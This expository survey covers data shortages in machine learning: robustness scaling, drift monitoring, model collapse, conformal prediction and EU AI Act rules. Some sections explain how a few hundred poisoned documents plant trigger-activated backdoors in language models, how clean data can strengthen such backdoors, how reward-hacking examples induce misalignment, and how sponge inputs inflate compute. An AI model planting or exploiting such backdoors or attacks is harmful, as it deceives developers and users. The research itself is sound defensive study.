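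Scaling up has limits as well. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. It reached 74% accuracy under attack, while ordinary accuracy on the same task was close to 100%. Their fitted curves for accuracy under attack level off near 90%. People also scored around 90% on the attacked images, because some alterations had changed what the picture appeared to show.

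Extra training data helps less when models are not trained specifically for robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data was associated with a drop of only 3.2 percentage points in the rate of successful attacks, compared with 13.4 points for ten times as many parameters. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects are hard to separate. The lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, came from a model trained on a carefully selected dataset, and models trained on about 155 times as much data only came close to matching it. The attacks were masks, corruptions and changes of style that the researchers did not tailor to each model, so the results are weak evidence about attackers who can study a model's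 parameters.

Defending a larger model may also take less computation relative to its original training. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers trained spam classifiers of different sizes on attacked messages until attacks succeeded only 10% of the time. This took about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. All the models were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so the difference came from model size, not the amount of pretraining data.

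### Poisoning by count or by fraction

ENISA recommends enlarging the training set as a defence against data poisoning, reasoning that more data dilutes the poison. This makes sense when the attack works by shifting an average. If a bank estimates the typical refund by averaging 1,000 records and ten are false, the false records carry 1% of the weight. With 100,000 records, the same ten carry 0.01%.

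Diluting poisoned data with clean examples is less promising against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the link the model learns between the trigger and the hidden behaviour. ENISA acknowledged in 2021 that a larger dataset helps more against attacks that lower overall performance than against backdoors.

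Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more to the success of a poisoning attack. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and about 10 to 40 training tokens per parameter. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

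The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The evidence covers simple behaviours in models far smaller than today's largest. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

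Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael's ordinary questions in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

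The extra training time did not cause this. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, still without clean ones, produced at most 4% German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the training data cannot show which of them goes with German. Training favours the link to the task because it requires a smaller change to the model, and that link has no effect in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

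*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and *q* is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the curve, so the good match with the experiment is not independent confirmation.

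The formula also implies that clean data cannot make up for too little poison, and in the experiments the backdoor appeared only with about 500 or more poisoned lists. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate of German back to zero.

The effect also appears outside German and outside language models. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on a task's grading, each with an instruction that asked for such behaviour. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when trained on the cheating examples alone, and 15.7% when four-fifths of the data was clean. In a small image classifier, adding correctly labelled digits raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. All the language-model tests involved fine-tuning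 small models on poisoned data the researchers had made themselves, so they do not show how common the effect is in practice.

ENISA's claim therefore holds for poison that shifts an average, but a large dataset is not a dependable defence against backdoors. The share of poisoned data still matters in some cases. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data used to train a model failed to create a general-purpose backdoor. A small dataset also has the advantage that people can inspect more of it. In the largest model's training data, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens. But a reviewer who tests a suspicious batch on its own may find nothing wrong, since the harm can depend on clean data that the developer adds later.

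### Revealing the training data

Membership inference is an attack used to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who confirms that someone's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, connected this attack to the generalisation gap. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of its training records and 21% of new ones. An attacker who knows the true labels guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model gets it right. The attacker therefore guesses "yes" for 99% of training records and 79% of others. The difference of 20 percentage points is the attacker's advantage over blind guessing, and it equals the generalisation gap. For a loss that ranges from 0 to *B*, a similar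 attack has an advantage equal to the gap in average loss divided by *B*. Models trained on small datasets tend to overfit and have wide gaps, so they tend to leak more.

A narrow gap can still leave some records exposed, because the gap is an average over all of them. The bank's fraud detector could treat a million ordinary payments alike and still memorise its three gift-card refunds. Yeom and colleagues also proved that membership inference can succeed without overfitting.

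Large language models are harder targets because most of the text in their enormous training sets appears only a few times. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters for the attacker to compare against. The attacks worked, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings (random guessing scores 0.5).

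Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that language models reproduced a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Training on scarce text for many epochs therefore adds a privacy risk.

The size of the training set also matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted sensitive text into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models memorised a password that appeared once in the smaller set better than the same password in the larger one. Diluting secrets with more data therefore offers some protection, but dilution is unreliable against backdoors.

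### Refusing harmful requests in languages with little data

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples, mostly in English or a few other widely used languages. To refuse requests in other languages, the model has to generalise from these examples. It may do this poorly if it has also seen little ordinary text in the language, since it may not recognise that a request means the same as one it has learned to refuse. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests far less often in several languages with little training data than in English.

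A later test, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), had more mixed results. Government institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the automated judge that scored the answers also varied, so some measured differences between languages could come from the scoring.

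Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of scarce safety data, because languages also differ in the quality of translation and in how well a model understands them. A model that fails to refuse may also give an answer too garbled to be useful. The shortage of safety research on languages other than English is clearer. Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) and found that even widely used ones received little attention. A developer may therefore lack the examples to train refusals in a language and the tests that would reveal the weakness.

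### Making data scarce on purpose

People who publish images or text sometimes want to stop others from training models on that material. They can alter it so that it looks almost the same to a person, but a model learns very little from it. Researchers call the altered items unlearnable examples.

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) added faint patterns to images to make a model's loss on them as small as possible. An image that already has almost no loss has little influence on training. The model learns to use the pattern as a shortcut to the label and ignores the object in the picture. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images altered this way classified only about 20% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with about 95% after training on the originals.

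The protection often fails against a developer who expects it. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 82% with simple processing, such as converting images to greyscale or compressing them. Training on adversarial examples also weakens the protection, because it discourages a model from relying on faint patterns.

Nightshade, a tool for artists, protects pictures by poisoning them: it alters them so that image generators trained on them learn false associations. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that recognised Nightshade's alterations with 99.98% accuracy, and a method for removing them. Text is harder to alter without being noticed because every change replaces a visible word or symbol, and routine cleaning may remove the changes.

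Protection also does less to limit a model's training data when only some publishers use it, since a developer can train on other publishers' unprotected pictures of the same subject. A publisher also has to choose the alteration before releasing the work, so a developer can keep a copy for years and train on it once someone has found a way to remove the alteration.

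## How can a data shortage be detected and reduced?

Developers can find some data shortages before release by measuring how much a model improves as they add training data. After release they mostly have to infer a shortage from changes in the inputs, because the correct answers often arrive late or never. They can then collect more labels, use information from other data, or limit which decisions the model makes alone.

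### Would more data help?

A learning curve shows whether error is still falling at the largest sample available. If the curve has flattened, more records of the same kind will barely help, and performance may be limited by the model or by the way the records describe each case.

*SPARC* (2026), a study of machine learning for materials discovery, tested how much more data would help with two small datasets, one with 99 records on polymers that help produce hydrogen and one with 160 on the stability of materials that help produce oxygen. The researchers trained the same kind of model, an ensemble of decision trees, on growing subsets of each dataset and repeated this over 20 random splits. At the largest sample, the fitted curves implied that ten more records would raise R², the share of variation the model explains, by 0.0079 for the polymer data but only 0.00007 for the stability data.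 The stability model therefore needs a better description of the materials or a different design. A bank would get a similarly flat curve for gift-card fraud if its records didn't show where refunds went.

Predicting how many more examples a model needs is difficult. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) studied an image classifier that needs 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy, and fitted four common formulas to its results on up to 600,000 images. The formulas' predictions of accuracy at 900,000 images were off by only 1 to 6 percentage points. But accuracy rises so slowly at that point that their estimates of how many images the classifier needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Mahmood and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the formula after each one. Most formulas consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated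 the number of images needed, so a developer can use one of each to estimate a range.

Some learning curves don't follow any of the usual formulas. *LCDB 1.1* reports that about 14% of its curves significantly broke the expected pattern, in which error keeps falling at a slowing rate. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 28% for a simple type of neural network. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) says that extrapolating from a pilot sample varies in accuracy, and cites better results from enlarging the pilot with similar outside data.

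### Counts and outside tests

Because the overall error rate can hide poor performance on a rare class, developers also need a table showing the number of training and test examples for each class and group, along with the error rate and its confidence interval. A row with only three examples is a warning of a data shortage, whatever its error rate. The table covers only the groups recorded in the data.

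Testing a model on data from another site can expose gaps in its training data that counting examples would not reveal. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested two public chest X-ray models on 22,433 images from a different source. Neither model reached the minimum average AUC of 0.75 that they had set in advance, so they used the models only to study monitoring methods and made no clinical claims.

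A model can also be tested on data from a later period. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. The model lost little or no accuracy on later records. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52, its performance fell clearly as they added older patients to the test data. If a hospital treated only younger adults in both periods, its model could pass the later-period test and still fail on older adults.

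### Watching the inputs after release

A distribution-shift test compares recent inputs with a reference sample from the period when the model worked well. The bank could take 200 payments from each period and calculate a distance between the two groups. It would then pool all 400 payments and split them at random into two equal groups 999 times. If nine of those splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the *p*-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 1%, and the bank can conclude that its payments have probably changed.

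A data drift test can detect changes that an overall performance score misses. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues examined 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024). A model's average AUC on the X-rays stayed fairly stable through the first wave, but a test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the change after a delay.

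The test needs a lot of data. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the proportion of male patients, samples of 500 images never gave a *p*-value below 0.1. With 4,000 images, which a small hospital might need months to collect, the test became significant only at a 40% increase. Sensitivity also depended on which patients became more common. The test could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%.

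A detected change is not necessarily harmful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when it raises the model's expected loss too far above its level under normal conditions. Badea and colleagues altered the numbers inside their models in directions that the last layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A test on the internal numbers still raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

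Common tests also raise alarms over harmless shifts in real data. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared 15 existing methods on 14 shifts, using pretrained models for data in tables. In one case, the model predicted people's income 9.4 points more accurately on the new data than on the old, but 12 of the 15 methods raised a false alarm almost every time.

Their own method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its predictions on the new cases while staying correct on a set of known ones. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the known ones, so if the model can satisfy both easily, the new cases probably lie outside what it has learned. The better of two versions caught at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% in the other. However, it also gave false alarms on nearly every batch in two of the harmless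 shifts, which involved bank marketing and diabetes patients.

An operator who confirms a harmful shift still has to find its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the inputs. If an update causes a bank's software to record payments in cents instead of euros, the bank needs to repair the software rather than collect more payment data. Leest and colleagues recreate both kinds of change on older data with known labels to estimate the effect of each. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved the estimates.

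### Calibration and late labels

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Among 500 payments that the bank's detector rates as 10% likely to be fraudulent, about 50 should be fraudulent. If 90 are, the detector has started to underestimate the risk of fraud in such payments. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the standard deviation is about seven.

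A calibration check can detect a fault that AUC misses. Badea and colleagues added the same constant to a model's raw score for every image. This changed all the probabilities but not the order of the images, so the AUC stayed the same. However, a detector that gives every payment a fraud probability of 0.02% would be perfectly calibrated on the bank's million records without being able to identify a single fraud. Errors in two groups can also cancel out, so the bank should check each group separately when it has enough labels.

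Calibration checks need true labels, which typically take 30 to 180 days to arrive for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Until the labels arrive, an operator can detect changes in the inputs but not changes in how those inputs relate to outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait the "blind period" and notes that fraudsters exploit it by changing tactics while keeping their payments statistically similar to honest ones.

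*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health model that slowly got worse, with an alarm set to go off when precision fell by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when labels were available immediately, but never went off during the test when they arrived a month late. The test lasted only about 34 days, which left almost no time for the delayed labels to reveal the decline. The result illustrates how late labels can delay detection, but it is not evidence that the alarm would have failed in a longer test.

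A model's decisions can prevent some labels from arriving. If a bank declines a payment, it usually won't learn whether the payment was honest. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that labels that are only late make a performance estimate out of date, while labels whose arrival depends on the model's decisions make it biased. The bank can correct the bias by investigating a random 2% of declined payments and counting each as 50 payments. The investigations cost money, and if there are few of them, the estimate will be imprecise.

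### Getting more from few labels

In active learning, the model helps choose which examples people label, often the ones it is least sure about. Suppose fraud depended only on whether a payment exceeded some unknown threshold, and the bank had 1,000 unlabelled payments sorted by size. It could find the threshold with about ten labels by labelling the middle payment, then the middle of the half that contains the threshold, and so on. If it chose payments at random, it would have to label most of them to be as precise. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* lists active selection among the conditions under which error can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

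Gains on real data are smaller but still useful. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani reported in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) that the best selection rule reached 5% error on handwritten digits with 295 chosen images, while random selection needed 835. The method fails when a model is confidently wrong. If the bank's detector rates payments from a new type of fraud as certainly honest, the rule will never choose them for labelling. The bank should therefore also label some payments at random, which it needs to do anyway to estimate error rates.

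Transfer learning starts from a model already trained on a related task with plenty of data, so the developer needs examples only to adapt it. Howard and Ruder, in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), adapted a pretrained language model to two tasks with 100 labelled examples each. It did as well as models trained from scratch on 10 times as many examples for one task and 20 times as many for the other. Almost all language applications now start from a pretrained model.

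Transfer helps less when the new task has little in common with the old one, and it can hide gaps in what the model has learned. The table models in *When to Trust a PFN* train on millions of artificial datasets, then use a user's examples to make predictions without further training. They are trained as if new cases come from the same source as those examples. In a test on forest types where this was false, accuracy fell by 83.5 points, and nothing in the prediction process warns the user of such a drop.

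Augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as mirrored or shifted photographs, so that the model learns to ignore differences that don't affect the label. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017), DeVries and Taylor reported that mirroring and shifting the CIFAR-10 images cut a network's error from 10.6% to 4.7%. The developer has to know which changes are harmless, because turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, and changing the amount of a payment may remove what made it suspicious. Even with fifty altered copies of the bank's three gift-card frauds, the model still has examples of only three frauds.

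Unlabelled data is often plentiful when labels are scarce. In self-training, a developer trains a model on the labelled cases, uses it to label the rest, and trains again on all the data. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used this method to add 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, raising accuracy under attack by more than five points over the best earlier results. They also proved that unlabelled examples could supply the extra data that robustness requires in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues.

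Self-training also turns the first model's mistakes into training labels, and repeating the process can make those mistakes worse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) tested this on a riboflavin (vitamin B2) dataset. The first step of the analysis was to select the variables that matter, and each round's model supplied the labels for the next. The selected variables drifted away from those chosen with the true labels, and prediction error rose.

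### Synthetic data and model collapse

A developer can also train on data from a generative model. This can work very well. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained used 300 million synthetic images. However, synthetic text and images are spreading across the web, and researchers disagree about what happens when each generation of models trains on the output of the last.

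In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, replacing the original data with generated data at each round. The models got steadily worse, which they called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the two stages they identified. In early collapse, the models lose the rare cases at the edges of the distribution. In late collapse, they produce a narrow range of outputs that bear little resemblance to the original data.

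Rare cases, which are already scarce in the original data, are the first to disappear from synthetic data because a generator can miss them by chance. If gift-card fraud accounts for three in every million payments, even a perfect generator has a 74% chance of producing no examples of it in 100,000 synthetic payments. If that happens, a model trained only on those payments cannot learn that this fraud exists, so the data it generates won't contain it either.

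Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They kept the real data and added each new batch of synthetic data to it, and their models did not collapse. They also proved a result for linear regression that shows why. Suppose each round produces a batch as large as the original dataset, with labels from the previous model plus random noise. If the new batch replaces the old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times its initial value. If the batches accumulate, the batch used in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data and adds 1/*i*² as much error. The total is at most

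1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6,

or about 1.64 times the initial error, however many rounds follow.

The two findings are compatible. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in a language-model experiment, performance declined only slightly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when training uses synthetic data alone, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

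Later work has made the case against pure replacement more precise. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for Gaussian data, the expected distance between the generated and the true distribution after *T* rounds is at least

1 − exp(−*T*²*d* / (128π*n*)),

where *d* is the effective number of dimensions and *n* is the smallest sample size. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, this guarantees a distance of only 0.2% after ten rounds but 63% after 200. Keeping as little as 1% real data changes this qualitatively, according to the same work.

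*Context Collapse* cites a much bleaker result, a proof of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data in a training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows. This happens because a fixed share of data with a consistent error biases the model, and adding more data in the same mixture can't average out that bias.

Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) lowers the share of real data from 100% to 15% over six stages and counts the rounds before performance drops below a threshold. In the regression example, ten accumulated batches give at most 1.55 times the initial error, which is stable by most standards. Ten batches of real data would have cut the error to about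 a tenth of the initial value, so the model has collapsed by the first paper's definition.

In the regression result, accumulating synthetic data limits the damage but never brings the error below its starting point, because a model's own output contains no new information about the task. A developer who is short of data therefore has to add information from another source to improve the model.

One way to reduce a data shortage is to generate synthetic examples and check each one reliably. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates a large pool of instructions, selects a small part of it, and uses a strong labeller to supply verified answers. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the verified data collected so far, so errors don't pass from one model's parameters to the next.

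Selecting training data carefully can also help. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model trained on 32,768 real images generated 10,000 more. Another 10,000 real images were added to the pool, and an entropy-based method selected 40,000 images from it to train the next model. This model beat both the original and a model trained on 40,000 images chosen at random from the same pool. The new real images may explain some of its advantage over the original, but they can't explain its large lead over the model trained on the random selection, since they were available to both selection methods.

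### Working safely with a gap that remains

When no remedy eliminates the data shortage, the operator can let the model abstain, which means passing the case to a person or another system instead of answering. Under the simplest rule, the model abstains whenever its highest predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold. This rule depends on the probabilities matching how often the model is correct, which may not be true of a model trained on too little data.

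Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It works with any model, though a poor model will produce larger sets. Suppose the bank has 19 disputed payments with known outcomes that it did not use in training, and wants its sets to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. For each payment, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, so worse predictions get higher scores.

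The bank sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, where *n* is the number of calibration cases, α is the accepted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.70, the bank includes in each new payment's set every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the model rates a payment 85% honest and 15% fraudulent, the set contains only "honest" and the bank can approve the payment. If the model gives 60% and 40%, the set contains both outcomes and the payment goes to a reviewer.

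*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out a short argument for the guarantee. If the new payment comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 18th smallest score is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%. This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 20 cases is equally likely. This assumption fails when a gang changes its methods after the bank has collected its calibration cases, so conformal prediction does not protect against the shifts described earlier.

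Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over many possible calibration samples. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky sample may give poor coverage. With 19 calibration cases, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes that with 100 cases, average coverage is between 90% and 91%, but a considerable proportion of predictors fall short of 90%. Under the standard theory, this proportion is about 45%. The paper recommends a stricter threshold that ensures a minimum coverage with a stated confidence. With 29 cases, for example, the bank could use the highest score as its threshold and be 95% confident of covering at least 90%.

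Coverage is also an average over all kinds of cases. On the bank's full stream of payments, sets that always contained only "honest" would meet the 90% target while missing every fraud. The bank can set a separate threshold for each type of fraud, but at 90% coverage it needs at least nine examples of each. With only three gift-card frauds, the formula sets the threshold at the fourth smallest score, which doesn't exist. The bank must then treat every refund to a gift card as possibly fraudulent and have a person check it, which is a sensible response to so little data.

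The guarantee doesn't apply separately to the cases that the model decides alone. If 20% of payments have sets with both outcomes, which are always correct, a 10% overall error rate means that the model is wrong on 12.5% of the payments it decides alone.

Human review works only if reviewers have the time and information to do better than the model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues suggest that hospitals log alarms from monitoring systems and have data stewards or a governance committee review them periodically. The hospital can then retrain the model, audit it more closely, or run a replacement in the background before relying on it. The researchers also warn that alarms based on small samples are noisier and can lead to alert fatigue, in which staff start ignoring alarms.

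Operators can avoid many such cases by limiting what a model may be used for. A hospital could use a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 only for patients in that age group, and the bank could process payments from a new country by older methods until it has enough labelled examples. The software should enforce these limits by checking each input, since staff may forget a restriction that appears only in the documentation.

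### The duty to identify data gaps in EU law

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to look for gaps in their data. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must assess whether the datasets they need are available, large enough and suitable. They must also identify any gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with the Act, and how to address them.

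The article requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, so a large dataset from the wrong country may not be enough. The article prescribes no minimum number of examples or statistical test, so developers must justify their own standard.

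The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud. The duty would therefore cover a bank's credit-scoring model, but the creditworthiness entry would not extend it to the fraud detector in the earlier examples.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements when it amended the Act in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products under Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

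The amendment also moved and widened a rule on sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Developers may use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The rule already applies, so developers of high-risk systems can rely on it to look for under-represented groups before Article 10 takes effect.

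## How can one input make a neural network do far more work?

Two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of work from a neural network. Engineers save time and energy by letting the system skip steps that most inputs don't need, but an attacker can look for inputs that make the system run those steps. The attack doesn't require a large volume of traffic, and the network's answers may stay correct.

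### Where the savings come from

Many networks pass each neuron's result through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer multiplies the outputs, called activations, by its parameters. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are zero, and density is the share that are not. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites an early study in which an average of 44% of operations involved a zero, and a chip that skipped them used half as much energy.

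An early-exit network has extra classifiers between its layers. If one of them is confident enough, the network saves work by giving that classifier's answer and skipping the remaining layers. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes Sloth, a 2021 attack by Hong and colleagues that alters inputs so that no early classifier reaches its confidence threshold, so each altered input goes through the whole network. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places Sloth at the start of this line of research. Sloth uses gradients, which an attacker normally calculates from the model's parameters.

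Both kinds of attack can at most restore the work that the shortcut had saved. If an early-exit network normally does 40% of its full computation, the worst input requires 2.5 times the average computation. If skipping zeros cuts energy use to 63% of the full amount, the worst input uses about 1.6 times as much energy as a normal one.

An input can increase the work much more in text models because the number of tokens can vary. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which a common English vocabulary splits into four tokens. A typing error that changes one letter of this 16-character word splits it into seven. The length of a translation also varies, so an input that delays the end marker can multiply the work until the output reaches its length limit. The same weakness exposes large language models to attacks that prolong their answers.

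### The first sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "sponge example" and considered three attackers. The first has white-box access, meaning it knows the model's parameters. The second has black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and measure the time or energy they take. The third can't take those measurements and has to reuse inputs that worked on a different model.

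The researchers' main search method was a genetic algorithm. It runs a pool of random inputs through the model and keeps the tenth that require the most computation. It then combines parts of the survivors, makes random changes and repeats the process. An attacker with white-box access can rank inputs by the estimated number of operations they need, while one with black-box access can rank them by measured time or energy. The other method, L-BFGS, uses the model's parameters to calculate which changes to an image would increase activations throughout the network. They used it only on images, since words can't change by tiny amounts.

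With white-box access, the genetic algorithm found short inputs that made four translation models use 4 to 31 times as much energy on a graphics processor (GPU), and take 4 to 26 times as long, as natural text of the same length. Tasks with a short, fixed answer were harder to slow down. In a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, the shortest sponge examples used 11% more energy and took no longer. Even random strings used more energy than natural text, up to 13.5 times as much on one task, because they split into many tokens.

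The third attacker had less success. Sponge examples found on one translation model made that model take 43 times as long on a GPU, but made three others take only 1.6 to 3.3 times as long.

The best-known result comes from Microsoft's commercial translation service. The researchers knew nothing about its model and could only time its responses. In each of four runs, they refined a pool of 500 inputs, all 50 characters long, over 50 rounds, or about 25,000 trials. Response time rose from an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text to a maximum of about 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

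If all the extra time was computation, one such request in 6,000 would double the service's load. But the factor of 6,000 compares the slowest input with the average ordinary one, and times varied widely within the pool. The researchers also assumed that no rate limit would interrupt the search. They reported the weakness to Microsoft. The result describes the service as it was in 2020.

Results on images were much weaker. Image classifiers usually resize every picture to the same dimensions and produce an output of fixed length, so the attacker can only try to reduce the number of zeros. Energy use rose by 1% to 3% in a simulation of a chip that skips zeros. On real GPUs, the difference was too small to observe reliably.

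### Flat images

An attacker can get the same effect on images without a long search. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) noticed that sponge images and the ordinary photographs with the highest density all had large areas of uniform colour.

They traced this to three steps that most image classifiers repeat many times. A convolutional layer compares small patches of the image with learned patterns, and where the image is flat its responses are close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts the responses, using numbers fixed during training. Finally, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. When the learned scale γ is positive, a response stays above zero if it exceeds the threshold

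θ = μ − β√(*v* + ε)/γ,

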